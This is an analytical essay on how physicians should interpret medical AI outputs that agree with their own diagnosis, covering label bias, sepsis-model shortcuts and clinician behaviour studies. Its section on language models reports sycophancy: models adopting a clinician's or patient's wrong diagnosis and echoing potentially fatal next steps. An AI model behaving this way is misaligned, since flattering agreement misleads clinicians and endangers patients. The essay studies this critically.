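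This benefit depends on her confidence being justified. If she is right only 60 percent of the time when she feels 80 percent sure, there will be 54 matches, 12 of them wrong. The total rises to 142, which is worse than scanning everyone. Free information can make the expected result worse only for someone who uses incorrect probabilities.

The same calculation shows how much the physician would gain by finding out whether the model is good. If she knew it was good, she would scan only the 26 patients in 100 with a mismatch and be wrong about 2, for a total equivalent to 42 scans. If she knew it was useless, she would ignore it and scan all 100. At even odds, the average is 71, compared with 86 if she has to decide without knowing. Validation would therefore save the equivalent of another 15 scans per 100 patients, slightly more than the 14 saved by using the untested model's matches.

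### When favouring agreement is rational and when it is bias

For decades, psychologists have studied people's habit of rating evidence more highly when it agrees with them, and have mostly treated it as a fault. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, showed 48 undergraduates two purported studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one supporting each side. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study that confirmed their own view more convincing, and Lord and colleagues reported that their beliefs shifted accordingly. A 1996 follow-up, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that people with moderate views sometimes, but not often, become more extreme after seeing mixed evidence. Scientific training doesn't remove the habit. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*,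 tested advanced science students and surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated research reports higher in quality when the reports agreed with their own views.

The physician who lowers her trust from 50 to 34 percent after a mismatch appears to be doing the same thing, and Lord and colleagues would not necessarily blame her. In a passage quoted in Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), they write that people may reasonably give more credence to studies whose results fit a known or strongly assumed truth. They criticise their subjects only for holding the original belief more strongly than their evidence justified.

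Kelly rejects even this defence, because it makes a person's conclusions depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Suppose a physician with no opinion about a film runs two untested classifiers, each 50 percent likely to be good. Classifier A returns "pneumonia", which makes her 70 percent sure of it. Classifier B then returns "not pneumonia". Judged against her new opinion, B is only 40 percent likely to be good, while A is still at 50 percent. If she had run B first, the figures would have been reversed, even though the order in which she ran the classifiers is the only difference between them.

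Kelly's objection is right about this physician, but it doesn't refute joint updating. If she recalculates from both outputs together, each classifier comes out at 40 percent, whichever output she saw first. Her mistake was not revising A's score after B had given her a reason to doubt it. In practice, few people will reconsider every earlier output this way, so the models a physician used first, or consulted on the days she was wrong, may keep a reputation they don't deserve.

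Two physicians can also come to trust different models. An output of pneumonia that raises one physician's trust in the classifier to 60 percent lowers her colleague's to 34 percent if he is 80 percent sure that the film does not show pneumonia. Both still move towards the output, and his probability of pneumonia rises from 20 to 37 percent. But if he thinks the model may be worse than a coin flip, he can take its answer as evidence for the opposite. Erik Olsson argues in *Why Bayesian agents polarize* (2020) that simulated groups move apart because their members judge a source by whether it says what they expect and also allow that it may be biased.

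Kelly is more lenient about uneven scrutiny. People tend to examine unwelcome evidence more closely, but he thinks the flaws they find are still real. If the physician rechecks a film because of a mismatch and discovers that the patient moved during the exposure, she has a good reason to discount the output. But she won't have rechecked the film behind a matching output, which may be just as blurred. Kelly concludes that people who know about this tendency should be less confident in the beliefs that have probably benefited from it. For the physician, these are mainly the diagnoses that the model confirmed.

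*Polarization is not standard Bayesian* states a rule of Bayesian updating that can be used to test for this kind of bias numerically: a person's present belief must equal her best estimate of what she will believe later. The physician's figures satisfy the rule, since her confidence is 90 percent after each of the 62 matches and 63 percent after each of the 38 mismatches, which averages to the 80 percent she started with. If she lets matches raise her confidence but explains away every mismatch, her average rises to 86 percent, while she is still right only 80 percent of the time. She could have predicted this rise before seeing any outputs, so it can't reflect anything she learned from them. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable shifts of opinion can be rational. He has to reject standard Bayesian assumptions to do so, and his argument would not make the 86 percent accurate.

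How much a mismatch should count against the model depends mostly on whether somebody has tested it. Suppose the physician is 99 percent sure that the classifier is good because a validation study tested it on patients like hers. One mismatch should lower that confidence only to 98 percent, but it should lower her confidence in pneumonia from 80 percent to 32. With the untested classifier, she could reasonably attribute much of the mismatch to the model and remain 63 percent sure of pneumonia. If she reacts the same way to the tested one, she is giving too little weight to evidence against her diagnosis.

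## How a model's output can repeat the physician's own opinion

A physician who gets ten matches in a row should suspect that the classifier is just reproducing her answers, and real models can come close to doing this. Their makers may have trained them on physicians' diagnoses. Their inputs may include the tests and drugs that physicians order once they suspect a disease. And a physician who consults a language model often types her own diagnosis into it. In each case, the output may be accurate but add little to what she already thought.

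### Labels taken from physicians' diagnoses

Training fits a classifier's outputs to the labels on its films, so a wrong label pushes the model towards the mistake. Developers often take labels from hospital records, and the 2024 review *Bias in medical AI* points out that a recorded diagnosis reflects one care provider's subjective decision. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a review from July 2026, adds that social inequities and a lack of resources can shape that decision.

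The harm done by wrong labels depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) distinguishes random label noise from label bias, such as habitual underdiagnosis. In an invented example, 100 training films show a wedge-shaped shadow at the edge of the lung, and 60 of these patients have a clot while 40 have pneumonia. If physicians mislabelled one film in five at random, 56 films would still be labelled "clot" (48 of the 60 clots and 8 of the 40 pneumonias). The classifier would learn to output "clot" for this shadow, which is the more likely diagnosis. If physicians instead habitually took the shadow for pneumonia and recognised only 20 of the 60 clots, 80 films would be labelled "pneumonia", and the classifier would learn to output "pneumonia" with a score of about 0.80.

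Testing the classifier against chart diagnoses, the same kind of label it was trained on, would hide the problem. Its output of "pneumonia" would match the chart for 80 of the 100 patients but be correct for only 40. A classifier trained on CT results would output "clot" and be correct for 60, but it would match the chart for only 20. A hospital that used chart diagnoses to compare the two would therefore choose the less accurate one. A physician who usually accepts outputs that match her expectation would also be pleased with that classifier, because it would often agree with her.

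The 2023 article cites a study that found a lot of label noise in the standard chest X-ray datasets, especially for the oldest patients. The article gives this as an example of mainly random noise, which is somewhat reassuring. Random noise increases the amount of data developers need and makes a model look less accurate than it is.

To detect habits a model has learned from physicians, testers need a reference standard that doesn't come from physicians reading the same evidence. *Advancements in Oncology with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that developers compared several breast screening models with radiologists instead of with biopsy results, and suggests adding interval cancers to the test set. These cancers appear between screening rounds, often after radiologists have read a mammogram as clear, so a model that had only learned to copy radiologists would miss many of them.

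Some developers use labels that several readers agree on. *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (2023) describes these as a better standard than one reader's labels, though still imperfect, because they reduce random errors and the biases that come from a single reader's background. Such labels would not help with the wedge-shaped shadow, because all the readers would call it pneumonia.

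Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is even harder to label because no single test settles the diagnosis. Researchers instead define it by rules, some of which depend on what clinicians did. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used the common Sepsis-3 definition, which requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. An infection counted as suspected if clinicians had ordered a body-fluid culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everybody missed would therefore be labeled as not having it, and a model's correct alert would count as a false alarm.

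Definitions of this kind cause another problem if the measurements that define sepsis are also among the model's inputs, because the model can then partly recalculate the definition. *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019) avoided this circularity by having clinicians judge which patients had sepsis, but the labels then again reflect the clinicians' habits.

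Rule-based labels can also come late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians who read vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model that predicted that onset time exactly would often confirm what the clinicians had concluded hours earlier.

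### Inputs that record physicians' suspicions

When the emergency physician suspects sepsis, she orders blood cultures and a lactate test (lactate often rises in severe illness) and perhaps starts antibiotics. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021) calls such entries in the record clinician-initiated data. They are much more common among patients with sepsis, so a model that uses the record can raise its score because of them, even before a result has come back. If an alert then appears, it matches her suspicion partly because her own orders raised the score.

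Repeating the physician's opinion differs from ordinary data leakage, in which a model uses information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, explain that an order already in the record is a legitimate input, so the usual leakage checks don't flag it. They cite an analysis of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models received only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. These models came close to the published accuracy of models that had the full record.

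The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside the record software of hundreds of US hospitals. Its first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They measured its accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5. They calculated this figure three times and each time discarded more of the later predictions:

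| Predictions counted | AUROC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the first order for cultures, lactate, antibiotics or fluids | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria. When Kamran and colleagues removed the predictions made after these orders, the model did no better than chance.

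The Epic model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 partly because there is less information of every kind early in a hospital stay, not just fewer orders. Kamran and colleagues tested a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders, and its AUROC still fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. That leaves only about 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall as evidence that it relied on clinicians. Whatever the cause, the Epic model's agreement was of little use to a physician who already suspected sepsis, and the model gave hardly any warning to one who didn't. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) reports that in two county emergency departments in 2023, the same version alerted physicians a median of 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis.

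Epic's second version, released in 2022, performs much better than the first, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, where its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92. For predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the range was still 0.80 to 0.90. When it flagged sepsis correctly, it was ahead of clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site. So the new version doesn't seem to depend much on orders. But under the study's definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics, so part of this accuracy may come from predicting whom clinicians will treat for infection. Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

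Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version in a Massachusetts hospital system and got a less reassuring result. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and this didn't fall when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. But their version of the definition set the onset of sepsis at the time of a culture or an antibiotic, so the cut-off can't have removed many predictions, which makes the unchanged AUROC weaker evidence. The AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, which is not part of the definition.

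Even that fall is hard to interpret. The alerts' precision, averaged over all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time, probably because sepsis was more common among the patients left in the comparison. Yang and colleagues warn that a cut-off changes the mix of patients, so the difference in accuracy doesn't measure how much the clinicians' judgement contributed.

They recommend choosing an observable sign of suspicion in advance, counting only the predictions that precede it, and repeating the test with other signs. Deleting the orders from the inputs isn't enough, because nurses and physicians also measure a patient's blood pressure more often when they are worried about her, and the frequency of the measurements remains in the record. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* (2024) similarly divided the patients with sepsis by whether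 staff had ordered sepsis screening or a blood culture within 30 minutes of triage, and separately evaluated the models on the patients with neither order, whom a second opinion could help most.

Developers can also change the prediction task. In a case study in *Tempo* (2025), two data analysts examined a model that predicted whether a patient would receive vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in the next eight hours. Its predictions depended heavily on earlier treatment, which the clinicians would already know about. One analyst rebuilt the model without patients who had received vasopressors in the preceding eight hours. The other kept only moments when the patient had never received them. Accuracy rose slightly in this second version, so removing a shortcut does not always make a model worse.

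### Language models that echo a stated diagnosis

A physician can give a language model her opinion directly, for example by mentioning that she suspects pneumonia when she summarizes a case and asks for the most likely diagnoses. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward agreement over truth and lead to sycophancy, a tendency to fit the answer to the user's view. Sycophantic agreement is often easy to see, but an echo of the physician's diagnosis can be harder to spot because it may appear in a list that reads like the model's own analysis.

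In a March 2026 experiment, researchers measured how much of a clinician's opinion models repeat in their output. They used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models released before 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Qwen3 and LLaMA-3.3. Running these with different amounts of reasoning gave 21 variants. Each variant worked on each case 20 times under three conditions: with the case alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps added, or with a flawed list added. The flawed list left out the correct diagnosis and included next steps that an inexperienced physician might take. The researchers instructed the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

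The models' answers moved towards the clinician's. The share of runs in which the two had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8 to 93.5 percent, and for next steps it rose from 20.3 to 53.8 percent. When given an expert's list, models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. The correct diagnosis was on that list, so the researchers could not tell whether this gain came from better reasoning or from copying. When given a flawed list, models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often.

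There is a case for letting the model use the physician's opinion as evidence, since she has examined the patient. But the model's output then partly reflects her opinion, so she counts her own judgement twice if she treats it as an independent second opinion.

The researchers also argued with the models. When a model had chosen a wrong diagnosis, they argued for the correct one, and when it had chosen the correct one, they argued for a plausible wrong one. A physician would like the model to switch in the first situation and hold firm in the second. The last column divides one rate by the other, to show how much more often a model came round to a correct clinician than to a mistaken one:

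| Model | Switched to the correct diagnosis | Switched to a wrong diagnosis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5, least reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, most reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 4.2 |

The researchers described models like GPT-4o as conformist and models like Qwen3 Thinking as dogmatic. To compare models, we divided the rate at which each accepted a physician's correct diagnosis by the rate at which it accepted a wrong one. This works like a likelihood ratio, but it is approximate because the two rates come from different cases. If a physician persuades GPT-4o to accept her diagnosis, she has learned nothing about whether she is right, because it would almost certainly have accepted the diagnosis whether or not it was correct.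 If she persuades GPT-5 at the highest reasoning setting, her odds of being right go up about fourfold. However, at that setting GPT-5 kept its wrong diagnosis in about three quarters of the cases where the clinician was right.

When clinicians gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis, the effect on the model was inconsistent, and a physician can't be expected to know how her model will respond. GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting gave up a correct diagnosis in 45.7 percent of cases when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one, and in 16.5 percent when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often with reasons (42.9 percent) than without them (73.9 percent).

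Echoed next steps can do more direct harm than echoed diagnoses. Clinicians rated the flawed steps in the experiment by how badly they could hurt a patient, from mild harm to death. The researchers then ran each model 20 times on the same input and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced echoing by 62.7 percent for steps that could cause mild harm, 57.9 percent for moderate harm, 76.3 percent for severe harm and 83.5 percent for death.

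The starting point for these reductions appears to be every harmful step that came up at least once in 20 runs, so a physician who would have run the model only once gains less than the figures suggest. The filter also discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps from the expert lists. And it can't catch an echo that comes back nearly every time, since all 20 runs contain the same opinion. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 still repeated about 30 percent of the potentially fatal steps after filtering. (The published percentages imply that there were only 27 such steps, so the figures for this category are rough.)

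A physician can also tell the model that she is unsure. The researchers tested this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by adding a sentence that expressed low confidence in the clinician's list. A flawed list had reduced how often GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis from 75.5 to 65.1 percent, and the added sentence eliminated this drop. It did the same for the other two models, and an expert list still helped. But the sentence did not reliably reduce how often GPT-5 repeated potentially fatal steps. That rate was 40.7 percent with the original wording and between 37.0 and 51.9 percent with the three wordings the researchers tried. Physicians who are confident but wrong need this sentence most and are also the least likely to add it.

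Newer models still sometimes adopt users' mistaken beliefs. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (October 2026) had patients press a mistaken belief on language models over three turns. On average, the models adopted the belief 23.2 percent of the time, rising to 32.1 percent when it closely resembled the correct diagnosis. A physician's wrong diagnosis will usually resemble the correct one in this way. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted beliefs close to the correct diagnosis in only 15.7 percent of conversations, but it changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 percent, so pressure can also produce a disagreement that is only weak evidence against the user's belief.

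Models may defer more to physicians than to patients. *Why LLMs Give In* (August 2026) found that in longer conversations the odds of sycophancy were 2.62 times higher for physicians than for laypeople, and 2.19 times higher for medical students than for laypeople. If a model gave in to laypeople 5 percent of the time, it would give in to physicians about 12 percent of the time. The overall rate for questions about symptoms and diagnosis was only 5.5 percent, but many of these were textbook questions, such as what the symptoms of a disease are, which leave less room for a model to be swayed than a doubtful film does. Sycophancy also varied more between questions than between models, so a model's good average is weak evidence of how it will behave on a particular case.

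### One case with and without the physician's suspicion

Suppose the emergency physician gives a language model only her 68-year-old patient's symptoms, examination findings and X-ray appearance. The model answers "pneumonia". A colleague who has the same opinion about the same patient enters the same findings, adds "I think this is pneumonia", and gets the same answer.

To see what each answer is worth, assume that the only possibilities are pneumonia and a clot, that the physicians and the model working alone are each right 80 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. When the model knows the physician's diagnosis and would otherwise have disagreed, let it switch to hers at the rates from the March 2026 experiment. Per 1,000 such patients:

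| | Opinion left out | Opinion stated, GPT-4o's rates | Opinion stated, GPT-5's rates (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match, physician right | 640 | 800 | 682 |
| Match, physician wrong | 40 | 195 | 50 |
| Mismatch, physician right | 160 | 0 | 118 |
| Mismatch, physician wrong | 160 | 5 | 150 |
| Probability that a match is right | 94% | 80% | 93% |

The first physician can raise her confidence in her diagnosis from 80 to 94 percent. Her colleague, whose model switches to the physician's opinion as GPT-4o does, should stay at 80 percent, even though his model gives the same answer. He also loses nearly all the warnings about wrong diagnoses, because the model disagrees with only 5 of the 200 wrong diagnoses when it knows the physician's opinion, compared with 160 when it doesn't.

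At GPT-5's rates, stating the opinion makes a match only slightly less reliable, and it makes the model more accurate, since its answer is now right for 832 patients (the 682 and the 150) instead of 800. These switching rates come from cases where a clinician argued against the model's first answer, and a passing remark in the prompt may have a weaker effect. Real errors would probably not be independent, which would lower all the figures for a match except the 80 percent.

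A physician can check whether a model is repeating their diagnosis by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning it, preferably several times, since the same model can give different answers to the same question. If the physician suspected pneumonia and it is no longer at the top of the list, the model's first answer probably repeated their opinion. This check works only if that opinion is absent from everything the model reads. If the model reads the patient's record, its input may include "pneumonia?" from a triage note or X-ray request that the physician or a nurse wrote earlier.

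## What clinicians do when the model agrees with them

Even when a match is not an echo, the emergency physician still has to decide whether to send her patient home or keep looking for a clot. Psychologists have long worried that people in her position stop looking too early. Experiments with dermatologists, pathologists, radiologists and general practitioners give some idea of how clinicians respond to agreement, although most recorded whether clinicians changed their answer rather than whether they stopped looking.

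### Confirmation bias in diagnosis without AI

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* points out that confirmation bias also affects which evidence a physician looks for. Premature closure is the related habit of accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly. A physician can do this without favouring any particular diagnosis, for instance because other patients are waiting.

*Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* describes an experiment in which Mendel and colleagues led psychiatrists to an initial diagnosis of depression for a patient who had Alzheimer's disease. The psychiatrists then chose what to read from a list of 12 further items of information, six supporting each diagnosis. Thirteen percent looked mainly for evidence of depression, 43 percent looked mainly for evidence against it, and 44 percent searched evenly. Of those who looked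 mainly for evidence of depression, 30 percent reached the correct diagnosis, compared with 73 percent of those who looked mainly for evidence against it and 53 percent of those who searched evenly. Everyone whose final diagnosis was wrong also proposed the wrong treatment.

Psychiatrists who looked only for support were wrong much more often, but few searched that way. At these rates, about 41 of every 100 psychiatrists would make a wrong diagnosis, and only 9 of those 41 would have looked only for support. The others who were wrong had read evidence against depression and kept the diagnosis anyway. The psychiatrists also chose how to search, so those who looked for support may have been more convinced of depression, or less skilled, to begin with.

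Physicians also tend to accept a diagnosis that somebody else suggests. For *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, researchers gave residents eight cases, each with a suggested diagnosis that was wrong in half of them. The residents tended to accept the suggestions, and it made no difference whether the wrong ones came first or last. (A resident who accepts a wrong suggestion may never notice that it was wrong, so a bad run need not make her warier.)

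A matching output combines these two situations. The physician has her own diagnosis, like the psychiatrists, and receives one from another source, like the residents. She also gets supporting evidence from the classifier without having to look for it.

### Shared errors and what physicians did with them

Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the error classification behind the four combinations. Eleven physicians diagnosed recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with an explanation added. They made 330 diagnoses in all and described their reasoning aloud. More than two-thirds of the errors were false confirmations, in which the AI confirmed a physician's wrong diagnosis. Rosenbacke concluded from the interviews that physicians in these cases seemed to trust the AI blindly.

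A share of two-thirds is hard to interpret because it depends on how well physicians handle disagreements with the model, how accurate they and the model are, and how hard the cases are. If physicians resolved every disagreement correctly, they would be making the best possible use of the model, yet every remaining error would be a false confirmation. Eleven physicians are also too few to give a stable figure.

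In the melanoma experiment, false confirmations made up a much smaller share. After the 109 physicians saw the classifier's output with its explanation, they were wrong in 413 of the 1,508 readings, and 131 of these errors (32 percent) were wrong diagnoses that they had shared with the classifier and kept. The counts from Wies and colleagues also show how often physicians changed their minds:

| Before seeing the output | Readings | Physician then changed the diagnosis |
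|---|---|---|
| Both right | 853 | 58 (7%) |
| Both wrong | 150 | 19 (13%) |
| Only the model right | 359 | 199 (55%) |
| Only the physician right | 146 | 64 (44%) |

Physicians changed their diagnosis in 8 percent of readings when the model's output matched it and in 52 percent when it didn't. They did slightly better than people who respond only to agreement, because they gave up a shared diagnosis more often when it was wrong. But they still kept 87 percent of the wrong diagnoses they shared with the model. The best physicians did no better, keeping 12 of 13, and the worst kept 37 of 41.

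Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the classifier. A physician who looks at a doubtful mole twice, weeks apart, may call it harmless the first time and a melanoma the second. Without a group that reread the images unaided, we can't tell how many of the 58 correct diagnoses the physicians would have changed anyway. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have put the physicians off.

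Without such a group, it is also hard to say how agreement affected the 131 readings. The physicians had made all 150 shared errors before they saw any output. The classifier failed to correct most of them, but it made a patient worse off only if the physician would otherwise have changed her mind. The classifier is much more likely to have caused the errors in the 64 readings where a physician gave up a correct diagnosis for its wrong one. Rosenbacke's classification sorts errors by who was right, though readers can easily mistake this for sorting them by cause.

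In a clinic, a false confirmation can do harm by persuading a physician with a nagging doubt to skip a biopsy she might otherwise have taken. This experiment excluded that harm because the physicians had only an image and two possible answers, with no option to take a biopsy.

Simply telling physicians to distrust agreement would also not help. In 926 readings, they kept a diagnosis that matched the model's, and they were right in 795 of them. If they had changed their answer in a random tenth of these readings, they would have corrected about 13 errors and made about 80 new ones. To do better, they needed further evidence or some sign of which matches were unreliable.

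### The dispute over how to count the errors

Rosenbacke and two co-authors had used the same data to criticise the original analysis of the melanoma experiment. They argued that researchers had focused mostly on physicians who overrule a correct model and had neglected false conflicts and false confirmations. According to Rosenbacke's thesis, new errors from false conflicts cancelled most of the improvement from adopting correct advice, and the problem was worse among the most experienced clinicians.

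Wies and colleagues agreed that these errors matter but found the classification incomplete. They added a fourth error, in which physician and model are both right and the physician then switches to the wrong diagnosis, and also counted the four ways of ending up right. Counting only errors would include the 160 readings in which physicians overruled a correct model but omit the 199 in which they adopted its answer.

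On these counts, false conflict errors cancelled about a third of the improvement (64 against 199) for the version of the model with explanations, so the claim that they cancelled most of it is too strong, at least for that version. The losses exceed half the gains only if we add the 58 correct diagnoses that physicians abandoned after a match, an error the original classification left out. Overall, wrong diagnoses fell from 509 to 413.

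Both sides agree that the best physicians got worse with the model. Their errors rose from 26 to 38 in 205 readings, and 8 of their 20 new errors came after the model had agreed with a correct diagnosis. The grouping artefact mentioned earlier may explain part of this, because people selected for a high score on a few images usually score lower the next time, with or without AI. The same effect would exaggerate the improvement among the worst physicians, whose errors fell from 145 to 99.

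The sharpest disagreement is about those weaker physicians. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that AI helped these physicians eliminate true conflict errors. Wies and colleagues replied that the data disprove this, because the weakest physicians overruled a correct model in 50 percent of such cases, compared with 45 percent for all physicians. The two sides are counting different things. The weaker physicians were no more likely than others to adopt a correct answer, but they had so many wrong diagnoses that they corrected 52 this way in 272 readings, compared with 7 in 205 for the best physicians.

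Rosenbacke says the melanoma data confirm the results of his own study. A bachelor's thesis, *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (Rosenbacke, 2026), reports a similar pattern in 4,905 decisions by dermatologists, who rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI agreed with it. The thesis almost certainly reuses data from the melanoma experiment rather than adding a third set of evidence, because 109 physicians who each read 15 images in three phases make exactly 4,905 decisions.

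### Whether physicians give more weight to advice near their own

When physicians estimate a quantity instead of making a yes-or-no diagnosis such as melanoma, an experiment can measure how far a model's output moved their answer as well as whether they changed it. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone and then, after a two-week gap, did so again with a real model's estimate beside each image.

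Rosbach and colleagues then calculated how far the final estimates followed the model's figure and how far they followed the expert's own first figure. They used only readings in which both the first and the final estimate were more than five points from the reference count:

| | Model within 15 points of the first estimate | Model further away |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the model's figure | 0.60 | 0.43 |
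| Weight on the expert's own figure | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

They interpret this as confirmation bias, because the experts seemed to rely more on the model when it shared their error. The experts could also have been reasonably updating their beliefs about an untested model.

The choice of readings may have produced part of the difference. Suppose an image contains 40 percent tumour cells and two pathologists both estimated 60. One always adopts the model's figure, and the other always moves halfway towards it. If the model says 52, they end at 52 and 56. Both are still more than five points off, so both readings stay in the analysis, and the average weight on the model is 0.75. If the model says 42, they end at 42 and 51. The first is within five points of the truth, so her reading drops out, leaving only the second, with a weight of 0.50. The analysis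 would therefore show a preference for advice near the pathologists' own estimates, even though both treated near and distant advice alike.

The analysis kept near advice only when it was wrong, while distant advice could be right or wrong. Rosbach and colleagues report that the model's detections were highly accurate on about half of the images, so the filter on final error could have removed many readings in which experts correctly followed distant advice. It is uncertain how much of the gap between 0.60 and 0.43 this explains. A comparison that kept every reading, whatever the final error, would be more convincing.

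A second problem is that experts are inconsistent. A pathologist who looks at an image again after two weeks will form a somewhat different opinion, so her first estimate is only a rough guide to what she thinks now. If the model's figure is close to her first estimate, it is probably also close to her new opinion. The calculation may then count some of the weight she gave to her second look as weight given to the model.

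A simpler explanation for the difference in confidence is that experts and the model probably come closer together on clear images, which experts also feel surer about. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *What's the Difference?*, assigning agreement at random in a study of 81 laypeople. Participants chose a diagnosis for a described set of symptoms, then heard a scripted AI recommendation that either confirmed or contradicted it, whatever they had chosen. They changed their diagnosis in 1.2 percent of trials after confirmation and in 45.7 percent after contradiction. Their confidence rose after confirmation and hardly moved after contradiction. Agreement therefore seems to make people surer, regardless of how hard the case is. Clinicians may react less strongly, since they have better grounds for their own opinions.

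Rosbach and colleagues also put a ten-second timer on half of the images, expecting haste to increase confirmation bias. With the timer, the experts relied more on the model, with average reliance rising from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. But how closely they followed the advice was less closely tied to how near it was to their first estimate. Each extra point between the model's estimate and the expert's first estimate left the final estimate 0.65 points further from the model without the timer, and 0.56 points further with it.

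They take this fall as a sign that confirmation bias had weakened, possibly because automation bias had taken over. However, a pathologist with no preference for advice close to their own estimate would produce the same two figures by giving the model a fixed weight of 0.35 without the timer and 0.44 with it. Greater reliance on the model could explain the whole change, so the experiment doesn't show that time pressure protects against false confirmation.

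Psychologists have found a similar preference in triage. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (2024), Bashkirova and Krpan asked mental health professionals and students to make a preliminary diagnosis from a written case, then showed them a mock AI recommendation. According to a summary by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, participants trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Rosbach and colleagues add that psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their opinion. The result on trust is more informative than the result on acceptance, because accepting a matching recommendation only means keeping one's own diagnosis.

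### Counting the same evidence twice

A match is worth less when physician and model share evidence, and economists call the failure to allow for this correlation neglect.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this with 227 radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a working paper last revised in November 2025. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients, with or without an algorithm's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The algorithm dated from 2019 and was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards them but did not improve accuracy on average. The clinical history, which the algorithm had not been given, improved accuracy slightly.

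Gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. The predictions helped radiologists who had been unsure but harmed those who had been confident that a disease was absent. They also helped when the algorithm's score strongly indicated that a disease was absent, and did harm when the score was in the middle range. Correct updating would not produce such losses, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake in how radiologists updated.

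They compared each radiologist's estimate for a patient with and without the AI, and fitted a rule of this form:

> log odds with AI = b × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × (log odds without AI)

Someone who updated correctly would have b and d equal to 1 and would use a likelihood ratio that takes account of what she already knows from the film. The rule that fitted best had b at 0.26 and d at 0.87, and it used the likelihood ratio that would be correct if the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own reading were independent. The radiologists thus gave the AI too little weight and also ignored its overlap with their own evidence. (Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, but the two rules that allowed for overlap fitted much worse.)

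These two mistakes partly offset each other after a match. Suppose a radiologist is 80 percent sure of a disease and the model, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent, answers yes or no. Applying the estimated weights to this invented case, and leaving out the rule's constant term, gives the last row of the table:

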